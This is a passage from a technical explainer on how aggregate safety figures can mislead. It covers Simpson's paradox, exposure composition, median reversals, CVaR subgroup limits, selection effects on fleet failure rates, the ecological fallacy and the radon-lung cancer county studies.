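If the standard deviation of the improvement is below a third of the mean, no subgroup of 10% or more can be worse off on average. For subgroups of 1% or more, the threshold is about a tenth of the mean. The allocation system is far from meeting either condition, with a mean improvement of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 3.6, but this doesn't prove that a subgroup was harmed.

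Rates per unit of exposure also have a composition, made up of shares of the exposure rather than shares of people. Suppose human drivers cover 20% of their miles on motorways, with 1 crash per million miles there and 4 in cities. Their overall rate is 3.4. A self-driving fleet covers 80% of its miles on motorways, with 1.5 crashes per million miles there and 5 in cities. Its overall rate is 2.2, lower than the human drivers' rate even though the fleet is worse on both kinds of road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues on wider grounds, including equity and the transfer of risk from some people to others, that a lower net risk than a human driver's is not enough for acceptable safety. Failure rates per hour of operation are also rates per unit of exposure, and their composition can shift by itself as the weaker units fail.

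Exposure can also grow. If the crash rate per mile falls by 20% everywhere and everyone travels 50% further, each person's yearly risk rises by 20%. The per-mile figure is right, but calculating yearly risk also requires the mileage.

### Medians and other quantiles

A median ceiling of c requires at least half the population to be at or below c. As with a mean, the population can't meet the limit if every subgroup fails it. If fewer than half of each subgroup were at or below c, fewer than half of the population would be.

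Keeping the composition fixed prevents a reversal in the mean but not in the median, because the median is not a weighted average of subgroup medians. Suppose an AI system dispatches ambulances to two districts, with five calls in each district both before and after an update.

| | Minutes of delay, before | Minutes of delay, after | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 2, 2, 2, 10, 10 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 15 | 2 → 3 | 5.2 → 5.4 |
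| District B | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3, 3, 11, 11, 25 | 10 → 11 | 10 → 10.6 |
| Both districts | | | 10 → 3 | 7.6 → 8 |

The median and mean delay both rose in each district. The districts stayed equal in size, so the overall mean also rose, but the overall median fell from 10 minutes to 3. The median depends on how many delays lie above and below it, and the update cut several delays from 10 minutes to 3 while making others much longer.

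The district medians of 3 and 11 would not have been enough to calculate the overall median of 3. *Data Cube*, a paper on database queries, calls functions such as the median holistic, meaning that no fixed-size summary of each subgroup is always enough to compute the aggregate, whereas a mean needs only each subgroup's sum and count. A world model that stores only each district's median therefore can't in general be used to verify a predicate over the regional median.

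Shifts in composition also affect medians. *The Numbers Racket* (2012), on the blog The Big Questions, describes a farmer with a few 100-pound goats and many 1,000-pound cows. Later the goats weigh 200 pounds and the cows 2,000, but the farmer has bought so many goats that the median weight has fallen from 1,000 pounds to 200.

American wages show the same effect. *The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox* (Hern, 2013) reports that the US median weekly wage, adjusted for inflation, had grown by 0.9% since 2000, but had fallen by 7.9% for high-school dropouts, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for people with a degree. The journalist Floyd Norris, who noticed the pattern, explained that the workforce now contained many more graduates, who earn more.

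*Simpson's paradox and real wages*, on Allen Downey's blog, extended the comparison to 2019 and found a weaker pattern. Wages in most education groups were still lower than in 2000 or about the same, but dropouts earned slightly more. That gain might not mean that any of them got a raise, because the data cover only full-time employees, and the median rises if the worst-paid lose their jobs or go part-time.

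A falling median can also be a false alarm. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* reports that the inflation-adjusted median earnings of American men aged 25 to 44 fell from about $34,000 in 1982 to $33,000 in 2013. Over the same period, the median rose by more than $3,000 for white men, almost $1,000 for black men and $10,000 for the remaining group, most of whom were Asian, and was flat for Hispanic men.

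Quantile ceilings can conceal a great deal because they don't limit how bad the worst cases are. If 95% of ambulance calls must be delayed by 10 minutes or less, a district with 5% of the calls could wait an hour every time. More generally, when at least a share q of the population must be at or below c, the fraction of subgroup g above c is at most (1 − q)/w_g, where w_g is the subgroup's share of the population. A district with 20% of the calls could therefore have a quarter of them delayed by more than 10 minutes. The derivation is the same as for a mean, with "being above c" as the harm and 1 − q as its ceiling.

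### Average exposure as a stand-in for harm

Sometimes a specification limits exposure, such as the dose of a pollutant, because exposure is easier to measure than harm. A ceiling on average exposure works well if harm is proportional to exposure. If it isn't, the ceiling can fail to limit even the average harm across the whole population.

Suppose a person's harm equals the square of that person's exposure. Half the population has an exposure of 0 and the other half an exposure of 2. Mean exposure is 1, and anyone who calculated harm from that mean would get 1² = 1. The actual mean harm is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. For squared exposure, the error is exactly the variance:

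mean of x² = (mean of x)² + variance of x

Here the variance is 1. When exposure is more concentrated, the error can be arbitrarily large. If 1% of people have an exposure of 100 and the rest have none, mean exposure is still 1 but mean harm is 100.

A comparative predicate over mean exposure can indicate an improvement when mean harm has risen. Suppose harm is the square of exposure. If everyone starts with an exposure of 1 and later half have 0 and half have 1.8, mean exposure falls from 1 to 0.9 while mean harm rises from 1 to 1.62. This reversal doesn't require a difference in composition, because it can occur within a single subgroup. Capping each district's mean exposure wouldn't prevent it either, because exposure may vary within districts.

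A cap on individual exposure does limit mean harm. If exposure x causes harm x² and nobody's exposure exceeds M, then x² is never more than M·x, so mean harm is at most M times mean exposure. With M = 2 and a mean exposure of 1, the limit is 2, which a population with half at 0 and half at 2 reaches exactly. If the model includes harm as a variable, it is simpler to write the predicate over harm.

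Harm calculated from the mean exposure can also be too low when the curve is not a square. If harm begins only above an exposure of 1.5, a population in which everyone has an exposure of 1 suffers none, but the half-and-half population, with the same mean, suffers substantial harm. If each additional unit of exposure does less harm than the one before, harm calculated from the mean is too high instead.

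### Predicates over every subgroup or person

The predicate "r_g ≤ c for every g" rules out hidden violations by any group in the partition it uses. It also implies R ≤ c for any composition, since no weighted average can exceed its largest term. For the same reason, if every village meets the limit, so does any set of villages taken together.

Smaller or differently drawn groups are another matter. Each district can meet its limit while one street in it doesn't. Separate limits by age and by region also leave gaps. Take four groups of equal size, with these rates per 1,000:

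| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Old | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Both ages | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A rate can be exactly 10 in every age group and every region even when half the population belongs to combinations of age and region with a rate of 20. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found a milder version of this in a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, but looking at age and race separately did not reveal this variation.

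Li and colleagues propose a predicate that doesn't require naming the groups in advance. The modeller chooses a set of attributes, such as age, race and income, and a minimum share α of the population. The predicate limits the average loss in every group that those attributes can define and that makes up at least that share. The highest such average equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst α of a distribution.

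For the vaccine region, with type of settlement as the only attribute, the worst 10% are the villages, so the CVaR at 10% is 40 cases per 1,000. The worst half of the population consists of the villages and four-ninths of the town residents, and their average is 12.8. Li and colleagues also define a certificate, α*, as the smallest share at which the worst-case figure is still acceptable. With a limit of 10 per 1,000, the region's α* is 85%. The limit therefore holds for every group with at least 85% of the region's people, but smaller groups can exceed it even though the overall rate is 9.4.

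The guarantee doesn't extend to groups that depend on an attribute the modeller left out. It also takes more data. Cai and colleagues prove that estimating a CVaR can require about 1/α times as many observations as estimating a mean, or about 100 times as many for groups of 1%.

The finest version limits each person's own probability of harm. If r_i ≤ c for every person i, then every group meets the limit, however people are grouped. This requires a model that represents individuals, which can involve an enormous number of states. The guarantee is still only as fine as the model in other respects. For instance, a limit on each person's yearly risk could allow most of that risk to fall in one week.

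A comparative predicate can also be applied to each subgroup, but the overall rate can still rise when no subgroup's rate does. In the online service example run backwards, the subgroup rates fall from 1.5 to 1 and from 11 to 9 per 1,000, while the overall rate rises from 3.4 to 5. Anyone who wants both the subgroup rates and the overall rate to improve has to require both. For a fixed set of people, requiring that no individual's risk rise is enough to keep the overall rate from rising, because each person has the same weight in the average before and after.

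### The forms side by side

In this table, "later" and "earlier" also stand for a system and its baseline, and M is a cap on individual exposure.

| Predicate | Can it be reversed? | What can it conceal? | What follows if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate at most c | No | Any subgroup above c | r_g ≤ c/w_g, and at least one subgroup is at or below c |
| Total at most C | No | Any subgroup with a high rate | r_g ≤ C/n_g |
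| Mean rate no higher than a baseline or last year's | Yes, if compositions differ | Subgroups that got worse | The lowest later subgroup rate is no higher than the highest earlier one |
| Total no higher than before | Yes, relative to subgroup rates, if the population shrinks or its composition changes | Subgroups with rising totals or rates | At least one subgroup's total did not rise |
| Harm per unit of exposure no higher than before | Yes, if the mix of exposure differs | Worse conditions, or higher personal risk through more exposure | The lowest later rate per unit is no higher than the highest earlier one |
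| Quantile q at most c | No | How far the worst cases exceed c | At most (1 − q)/w_g of subgroup g is above c |
| Quantile no higher than before | Yes, even with a fixed composition | Worse outcomes on either side of the quantile | The lowest later subgroup quantile is no higher than the highest earlier one |
| Mean exposure at most c, with harm equal to exposure squared | As a ceiling, no; in comparisons, mean harm can rise as mean exposure falls | High mean harm from concentrated exposure | Mean harm is at most M·c if nobody's exposure exceeds M |
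| CVaR at level α at most c | No | Groups smaller than α, or defined by omitted attributes | Every group of share α or more that the chosen attributes define is at or below c |
| Every subgroup at most c | No | Smaller groups, and groups that cut across the partition | Every union of the subgroups is at or below c, whatever the composition |
| Every person's risk at most c | No | No group of people | Every group is at or below c under every partition |

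## Can a population's failure rate fall while every member's rises?

A population's failure rate can fall while every member's rises, because the weakest members tend to fail first. Those that remain are sturdier on average than the original population, and this can outweigh each member's decline. In the online service example, the overall rate fell because people joined, left or changed their habits. Here the failures being counted change the population's composition, without any outside cause.

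### Air-conditioning failures in a fleet of airliners

Reliability engineers describe ageing by the hazard, the failure rate among units still working. A rising hazard indicates wear, while a falling one seems to show that equipment becomes more dependable the longer it runs.

*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted 2000) analyses 213 intervals between air-conditioning failures on 13 Boeing 720 airliners. In the pooled data, the longer a system had run since its last failure, the less likely it seemed to fail in the next hour. But when Proschan analysed each aircraft separately, its failure rate was constant, and the rates differed between aircraft. The less reliable aircraft produced most of the short intervals, so a system that had already run for a long time probably belonged to a more reliable one.

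Failures are random, so some aircraft will have more than others by chance alone. University of Surrey's *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a blog post about Proschan's paper, describes a simple check for whether the units differ. If every unit has a constant hazard, the pooled failure times follow an exponential curve when the units are alike and bend upward from it when they differ. The check depends on constant hazards because wear bends the curve the other way and can hide the differences between units.

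### A fleet that wears out

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 units, half fragile and half sturdy. Both kinds are more likely to fail in their second year than in their first, and nobody replaces the units that fail.

| | Fragile | Sturdy | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: working units at the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Year 1: risk of failure | 60% | 2% | 31% |
| Year 1: failures | 300 | 10 | 310 |
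| Year 2: working units at the start | 200 | 490 | 690 |
| Year 2: risk of failure | 70% | 3% | 22.4% |
| Year 2: expected failures | 140 | 14.7 | 154.7 |

The fleet's failure rate fell by more than a quarter because the fragile share dropped from 50% to 29%.

*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) reviews the mathematics and includes a way to separate ageing from selection. The method resembles Kitagawa's decomposition but uses the survivors' composition instead of averaging the compositions in the two years. The 690 units that reached the second year had faced an average risk of 18.8% in the first. Ageing raised their risk by 3.6 percentage points, from 18.8% to 22.4%. Selection accounts for the 12.2-point drop from 31% to 18.8%.

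The fleet's failure rate can keep falling for years. If the risks keep rising by 10 percentage points a year for fragile units and 1 point for sturdy ones, the fleet's rate falls to 12.5% in the third year, 7.2% in the fourth and 6.3% in the fifth. It first rises in the sixth year, when no fragile units remain and the rate is 7%.

### Why selection equals a variance

The effect has an exact formula. Let r_g be the hazard of subgroup g at time t, and let w_g be its share of the units still working. The overall hazard is R = Σ w_g r_g. The subgroup loses members at the rate r_g while the whole population loses them at the rate R, so the subgroup's share changes at the rate

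dw_g/dt = w_g(R − r_g)

A subgroup with an above-average hazard therefore shrinks as a share of the survivors. Differentiating R with the product rule gives

dR/dt = Σ w_g (dr_g/dt) + Σ r_g w_g (R − r_g)

The second sum equals R² − Σ w_g r_g², which is the variance of the hazards with a minus sign. In words:

**slope of the overall hazard = average slope of the survivors' hazards − variance of the survivors' hazards**

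*Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts* (Vaupel and Zhang, 2010) proves this identity for cohorts in which every individual may have a different hazard. In one of its examples, half of a group of childless women are married and have first births at a rate of 0.5 per year, while the other half are unmarried and have a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance between the two rates is 0.04, so the overall rate is changing by 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 a year.

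In a group that nobody joins, selection can only lower the overall hazard, or leave it unchanged if all the members' hazards are equal, because the variance of those hazards is never negative. If each member's hazard is constant but the hazards differ, the overall hazard must fall, as in Proschan's data. If the members' hazards are rising, the overall hazard still falls whenever their variance is larger than their average slope.

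The yearly example has a similar formula, in which selection lowers the risk by the variance divided by the surviving fraction. That is 0.0841/0.69, or 12.2 points, as before.

### How little mixing it takes

Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, reached the same condition for two groups from a different direction. They wanted to warn engineers who pool failure data to get a larger sample. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the fractions of the original population that belong to each type and still work, and let g₁ and g₂ be the two hazards, with slopes g₁′ and g₂′. Their Theorem 1 states that the pooled hazard never rises if and only if, at all times,

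(Q₁ + Q₂)(Q₁g₁′ + Q₂g₂′) ≤ Q₁Q₂(g₁ − g₂)²

Dividing both sides by (Q₁ + Q₂)² turns the Qs into shares of the survivors:

w₁g₁′ + w₂g₂′ ≤ w₁w₂(g₁ − g₂)²

The left side is now the average slope, and the right side is the variance of a quantity that takes only two values, so the theorem is the two-group case of the identity.

In one of their examples, 70% of the units have lifetimes that follow a Weibull distribution, a standard model of wear, with a hazard that grows as the square root of age. The other 30% have a low, constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall at about t = 0.1, when 51% of the Weibull units are still working by their figures. Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the hazard of the Weibull units rises from 10.2 to 17.7, while the pooled hazard falls from 5.6 to 1.3.

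Mixing in a much smaller group can be enough. In another example, 95% of the units have a hazard that grows exponentially, and 5% have a constant one. The pooled hazard begins to fall after about a tenth of the ageing units have failed. Gurland and Sethuraman found that adding a constant-hazard group could make the pooled hazard fall for all the usual textbook models of ageing, at least from some age onward, but they also constructed an unusual distribution for which it could not.

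Some units in these mixtures have a constant hazard, so not every member's hazard rises. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example in which every member's does. At age x, the frail half of a cohort has a hazard of 0.0001e^(0.2x) and the robust half has a hazard of 0.0001e^(0.1x). The overall hazard climbs to about 0.062 per year around age 40, drops to 0.013 by age 48, and then rises again. Nearly all the remaining frail members die in those eight years, and from then on the overall hazard is practically that of the robust half.

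### Frailty and human mortality

Often nobody can see which members are fragile. Demographers then assign each individual an unobserved number z, called frailty, that multiplies a common baseline hazard λ(t). Someone with z = 2 always faces twice the baseline. If frailty at the start follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers) with mean 1 and variance γ, the overall hazard is

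R(t) = λ(t) / (1 + γΛ(t))

where Λ(t) is the baseline hazard accumulated up to time t. The fraction 1/(1 + γΛ(t)) is the average frailty of the survivors, which declines as the frailest die.

Suppose the baseline hazard is 0.02t per year and γ is 1. The overall hazard is 0.08 at 5 years and peaks at 0.10 at 10 years, when half the population has died. It then falls to 0.08 at 20 years and 0.06 at 30. Between years 10 and 30, each surviving individual's hazard triples.

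*Heterogeneity in populations and the paradoxes of survival* (Finkelstein and Cha, 2025) credits the gamma model to the British actuary Robert Beard, who used it in 1959. The paper explains all of these results by one principle, that the weaker subpopulations die out first. The shape of the overall hazard depends mostly on the baseline. When the baseline grows as a power of age, the overall hazard rises and then falls. *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) reports this pattern in an experiment with miniature light bulbs.

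Human mortality grows roughly exponentially through adult life. With an exponential baseline, the gamma model usually produces a plateau in the population's death rate rather than a fall. Vaupel and Zhang report that in countries with high life expectancy, the death rate appears to level off by about age 110 at 0.7 per year, so about half of those still alive die each year. In the model they fitted to Japanese women, each woman's mortality keeps rising by about 15% a year even after the population's rate levels off.

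The size of the hidden rise depends heavily on the assumed distribution of frailty. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, Vaupel and Yashin calculated the ratio of the baseline hazard to the overall hazard when 10% of a population is still alive and the initial variance of frailty is 1. The ratio is 10 for a gamma distribution and 3.3 for a log-normal one. They also note that a cohort of identical individuals could have the same survival curve as a mixed one, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

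A falling failure rate can also reflect real improvement. Jones (2014), in *Reliability Growth in Space Life Support Systems*, describes equipment whose failure rate falls because engineers find and remove the causes of failure. The space shuttle became significantly more reliable in this way, as engineers maintained and upgraded it after each flight.

### A predicate that the incident rate must not rise

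For a fleet, the trend predicate requires that the yearly incident rate never rise. The fleet that wears out meets this requirement for five years, even though every unit's own incident rate rises each year.

An improvement can also make a fleet violate the predicate. Suppose better maintenance halves the fragile units' first-year risk, from 60% to 30%, and changes nothing else. The fleet then has 160 failures in its first year, a rate of 16%. But 350 fragile units now reach the second year instead of 200, and the failure rate that year is 30.9%. The fleet satisfied the predicate before the improvement and now violates it, even though total failures over the two years fall from about 465 to about 420.

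*Heterogeneity's Ruses* describes the same effect in medicine. If doctors save frail children, more frail people reach old age, and the death rate among the old can rise. Care of the elderly may then seem to have worsened, even though no individual's risk has risen.

Comparing the fleet with a baseline doesn't avoid the problem. In the second year, the well-maintained fleet has a failure rate of 30.9% and the other fleet 22.4%, although each kind of unit faces the same second-year risk in both fleets. Randomly assigning units to the fleets would not help, because it makes the groups alike only at the start. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a treatment that lowers the hazard of frail patients by a constant amount. In a randomised trial, its measured benefit shrinks toward zero over time because both groups come to consist of robust patients. A safer comparison counts all failures since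 the start and divides by the original number of units, which here gives 42% for the well-maintained fleet and 46.5% for the other.

### What restores the predicate's meaning

If all units are identical, the variance is zero and the fleet's hazard is each unit's hazard. Nearly identical units are close enough for practical purposes. If the survivors' hazards all lie within d of one another, their variance is at most d²/4, so while the fleet's hazard is steady or falling, the units' hazards can be rising by at most d²/4 on average. For hazards within 0.02 per year of one another, that average rise is at most 0.0001 per year, each year.

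The units also have to stay alike. Finkelstein and Cha analyse units that start out identical but suffer random shocks, each of which permanently raises that unit's hazard. Units that suffer more shocks tend to fail sooner. If shocks arrive at a constant rate, the fleet's hazard levels off. If shocks become rarer over time, the fleet's hazard can rise and then fall, even though no unit's own hazard ever falls.

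Replacing failed units keeps the composition fixed only if the replacements match the units that failed. The fleet of fragile and sturdy units had a failure rate of 31% in its first year. Its rate in the second year depends on which units the operator installs as replacements.

| Replacement for each failed unit | Fleet's failure rate in year 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| A new unit, equally likely to be fragile or sturdy | 25.1% |
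| A new unit of the same type | 33.5% |
| A unit of the same type and age | 36.5% |

The rate can still fall with random replacement, because most of the failed units are fragile and only half of their replacements are. Replacing failed units with new ones of the same type keeps the mix of types constant but makes the fleet younger, which can cause a reversal later even if there is only one type. For example, if 1,000 new units each have a 10% risk of failure in their first year, 90% in their second and 100% in their third, and the operator replaces each failed unit with a new one, the fleet's failure rate is 10% in the first year, 82% in the second and 25.3% in the third. The rate drops in the third year because 820 of the units are then new. Erickson and Hammond, in *A Description of Expected Failure Rates of Newly Acquired Components*, simulated this kind of transition for the US Air Force.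 Once the mix of ages settles, it no longer changes the overall rate.

If the operator can't control the population's composition, the specification can track units by type and age. For example, it could require that second-year fragile units fail no more often than second-year fragile units did a year earlier. Ordinary wear would not violate this requirement, but a bad production batch or a decline in maintenance could.

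Tracking failure rates by type requires knowing each unit's type. Proschan could estimate a hazard for each aircraft because mechanics repaired the systems, which then failed again. A unit that fails only once gives a single failure time, which is little evidence of its type. Gurland and Sethuraman warn that analysts usually can't separate the populations in pooled data, and so may be unable to tell how much the mixing has distorted the failure rate.

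Comparing successive batches at the same age works even when the types are unknown, as long as each batch started with the same mix of types and faced the same risks up to that age. The maintenance example doesn't meet the second condition. Vaupel and Yashin show how to estimate the initial share of fragile units from the failure times when separate studies have established each type's hazard.

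## What do group-level figures reveal about individuals?

Figures about groups limit what can be true of the people in them, but the limits are often wide. To say anything more precise about individuals, an analyst has to add an assumption that the group figures can't confirm. The ecological fallacy is drawing a more precise conclusion without adding that assumption.

### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

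In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show how large the mistake can be. An ecological correlation treats each group as one data point, for example by comparing the percentage of each state's residents who were born abroad with the percentage who were illiterate. Robinson calculated such correlations for the 48 states and for the Census Bureau's nine regions, then compared them with the correlations among individuals aged 10 or over.

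| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The ecological correlations for race have the right sign but are about four times too large, or nearly five times for regions. For foreign birth, even the sign is wrong. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9% versus 3.1%), yet places with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Later researchers found errors in Robinson's state data and showed that the state correlation for foreign birth should be about −0.46, which leaves his argument intact.

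According to a short history quoted by Gelman (2011) in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, E. L. Thorndike described the ecological fallacy in 1939 and Selvin gave it that name in 1958.

### Splitting the covariance

A small example shows where the discrepancy comes from. Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and the residents of district B are older.

| | District A | District B | Both |
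|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated residents | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Severe cases among them | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Unvaccinated residents | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Severe cases among them | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Severe cases per 1,000 residents | 22 | 36 | 29 |

Vaccinated people have a lower rate of severe illness than unvaccinated people in each district and in the combined population, so this is not a case of Simpson's paradox. But the district with more vaccination also has a higher overall rate of severe illness, so the overall district rates alone would make vaccination look dangerous.

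Let X be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else, and let Y be 1 for a person with severe illness and 0 for anyone else. Their covariance is positive if vaccinated people are more often ill than unvaccinated people, and negative if they are less often ill. It always splits into two parts:

**total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between group averages**

In district A, the covariance is the vaccinated share times the unvaccinated share times the difference in rates, or 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.01 − 0.03) = −0.0048. In district B it is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.02 − 0.06) = −0.0096, so the average within-district covariance is −0.0072. Vaccination and illness are both below their means in district A and above them in district B. Vaccination differs from its mean of 0.5 by 0.1, and the illness rate differs from its mean of 0.029 by 0.007, so the between-district covariance is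 0.1 × 0.007 = +0.0007. The total covariance is −0.0072 + 0.0007 = −0.0065.

District figures contain only the +0.0007. With just two districts, the ecological correlation is +1, while the correlation among individuals is −0.08. The ecological correlation can be so high because averaging removes nearly all the variation between people, and a correlation measures how closely the remaining points follow a line.

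Robinson's formula is the same split written for correlations. Let r be the individual correlation, r_e the ecological one and r_w the correlation within groups. Let η_X² and η_Y² be the fractions of the variance of X and Y that lie between groups. Rearranged, the formula is

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

In the example, differences between the districts account for 4% of the variance in vaccination and 0.17% of the variance in illness, so the ecological correlation has a weight of less than 0.01 in the individual correlation. Robinson concluded that an ecological correlation almost never equals the individual one.

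### Redrawing the map

The between-group part also depends on where the boundaries run. Suppose the two districts consist of four neighbourhoods with 500 residents each.

| Neighbourhood | Vaccinated | Severe cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 50% | 14 |
| 3 | 50% | 40 |
| 4 | 70% | 32 |

Joining area 1 with 2 and area 3 with 4 produces districts A and B. If the authorities instead join 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, one district has 40% vaccinated and 35 cases per 1,000, and the other has 60% vaccinated and 23 cases per 1,000. The district with more vaccination now has less illness, although no resident's vaccination status or health has changed.

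Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. The size of the areas matters as well as their boundaries. When Robinson merged states into regions, both ecological correlations moved further from zero. Gehlke and Biehl had noticed the same tendency in 1934. Anyone who defines the districts used to report a safety figure can therefore influence, even unintentionally, whether an exposure seems harmful.

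### Radon and lung cancer in 1,601 counties

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from soil and rock into buildings. Studies of underground miners show that it causes lung cancer at high exposures. To estimate the risk at the lower levels found in homes, US authorities rely on the linear no-threshold model, in which added risk is proportional to exposure down to zero. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 15,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, and the National Academy of Sciences supported this estimate in its *Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR) VI Report* (1998).

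In *Test of the linear-no threshold theory of radiation carcinogenesis* (1995), Bernard Cohen compared average radon levels in homes with lung cancer mortality in 1,601 US counties. Mortality fell as radon rose, with or without a correction for smoking, and the slope differed from the linear no-threshold model's prediction by about 20 standard deviations. Cohen found that 54 socioeconomic factors, geography, altitude and climate explained only a small part of the discrepancy. He concluded that the model fails for radon.

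Cohen knew about the ecological fallacy and had an answer to it. County data can't show whether radon causes cancer, the argument goes, but they can test whether the relationship is linear. Suppose a person with exposure r has a lung cancer risk of a(1 + br), with the same a and b for everyone. Averaging over a county gives

M = a(1 + b r̄)

where M is the county's mortality and r̄ its average exposure. The spread of exposure within the county drops out, as it would not if harm were nonlinear. Smith, Field and Lynch (1998), in *Residential 222Rn exposure and lung cancer*, report that Cohen compared this to the common practice of estimating deaths from a population's total radiation dose.

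The weak point is the assumption that a is the same for everyone. In a reanalysis of the county data, Heath, Bond and colleagues (2004), in *Residential Radon Exposure and Lung Cancer Risk*, assumed that smokers have 12 times the baseline risk of non-smokers. If a varies from person to person, with mean ā, the county average becomes

M = ā(1 + b r̄) + b·Cov(a, r)

where the covariance is between baseline risk and radon exposure within the county. Mortality could then fall as radon rises, even if every individual's risk is linear, because high-radon counties have fewer smokers and so a lower ā. The covariance term can also matter, for instance if smokers tend to live in homes with less radon.

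Cohen calculated that smokers' lower exposure has a trivial effect, and the formula supports this. In the linear model, radon only adds risk, so M can't fall below ā however the exposure is distributed within a county. A large and steady fall in mortality would therefore have to come mainly from differences between counties in ā, that is, in smoking and other causes of lung cancer.

*Smoking as a Confounder in Ecologic Correlations of Cancer Mortality Rates* (Puskin, 2003) shows how large those differences would have to be. Men's lung cancer mortality was 8.7% lower for each additional 37 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), whereas estimates based on the miners imply that it should be 7–11% higher. If smokers have twelve times the risk of non-smokers, smoking prevalence would have to be about 10 percentage points lower per 37 becquerels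 to explain this discrepancy. In Cohen's smoking estimates it is only about 2 points lower, judging by Puskin's regression coefficients. Including these estimates in the regression reduces the fall in mortality from 8.7% to 6.1%.

So the dispute is largely about whether the smoking estimates are good enough. *Tests of the linear-no threshold theory for lung cancer* (1994), an earlier paper by Cohen and Colditz, argues that even a perfect negative correlation between radon and smoking could not explain the discrepancy. But that argument depends on how much smoking varied between counties, which nobody had measured, so Cohen had to estimate it from state figures. Heath and colleagues add that two counties with the same percentage of smokers may differ in how many cigarettes those people smoked and for how long.

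Puskin looked for signs of smoking in other cancers. Among men, mortality from oral cancer fell by 10.2% for each additional 37 becquerels of radon, and mortality from cancer of the larynx fell by 8.5%. Both diseases are strongly linked to smoking, but inhaled radon delivers far less radiation to these tissues than to the lungs. Cancers of the colon, breast and prostate, which are not linked to smoking, showed no significant fall. This is good evidence that people in high-radon counties smoked less, and that the difference was larger than Cohen's estimates suggest. However, if radon also causes lung cancer, lung cancer mortality should have fallen less steeply than mortality from the other smoking-related cancers, and it did not. Puskin suggests that smoking may have distorted the lung cancer figures more, or that the radon measurements may not reflect past exposure well.

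The decline was also less regular than a single slope implies. After adjusting for smoking, Heath and colleagues found a decline only below about 50 becquerels per cubic metre and a roughly flat line from there to 175. Smith and colleagues found that the large negative association disappeared in Iowa when they used more recent lung cancer figures.

*A parallel analysis of individual and ecological data on residential radon*, by Darby, Deo and colleagues, used data on individuals in south-west England to compare the two kinds of analysis. In the individual analysis, a person exposed to 100 becquerels per cubic metre had an estimated 1.12 times the lung cancer risk of someone exposed to none, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.27. Analysing the same data by area gave a badly biased estimate for one of the two counties unless the analysis took account of whether places were urban or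 rural. That variable made little difference in the individual analysis, and most recommended methods for improving ecological studies would not have singled it out. An ecological study that checks 54 other variables could therefore still be biased.

Researchers have since pooled individual records from many such studies. Darby, Hill and colleagues, in *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer*, combined 13 European studies covering 7,148 cases of lung cancer. Chen and Moir (2013) write in *A Look at the Grouping Effect on Population-level Risk Assessment* that such pooled studies show radon in homes poses a similar risk to radon in mines. They also found that figures for whole Canadian provinces and territories can obscure even the effect of smoking.

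*Epidemiology Without Biology*, which criticizes the linear model, argues that Cohen rebutted every objection and that the European analysis assumed a linear relationship instead of testing it. The second point could be fair, but it doesn't make up for the missing smoking data for US counties. A more recent county study, *Evaluating county-level lung cancer incidence from environmental radiation exposure*, again found slightly less lung cancer where radon was higher, and gave the ecological fallacy as one possible reason. Heath and colleagues point out that the same doubts would apply if the county data had shown a positive relationship.

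### What follows from the totals alone

Some conclusions about individuals need no further assumptions. Suppose a share x of a district's residents is vaccinated and the district's overall rate of illness is y. If the rate is b₁ among the vaccinated and b₀ among everyone else, then

y = x b₁ + (1 − x) b₀

The analyst knows x and y but not b₁ and b₀, so there is one equation with two unknowns. However, both rates must lie between 0 and 1. Solving for b₁ gives (y − (1 − x)b₀)/x, which is highest when b₀ is 0 and lowest when b₀ is 1. Therefore

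max(0, (y − (1 − x))/x) ≤ b₁ ≤ min(1, y/x)

Duncan and Davis published these bounds in 1953. Their upper bound on a subgroup's rate is c/w_g with the observed rate substituted for the ceiling c.

The bounds can be informative when a group makes up most of the population. If 90% of a district is vaccinated and 70% of all residents have antibodies, then between 67% and 78% of vaccinated people have them. The rate among unvaccinated people could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

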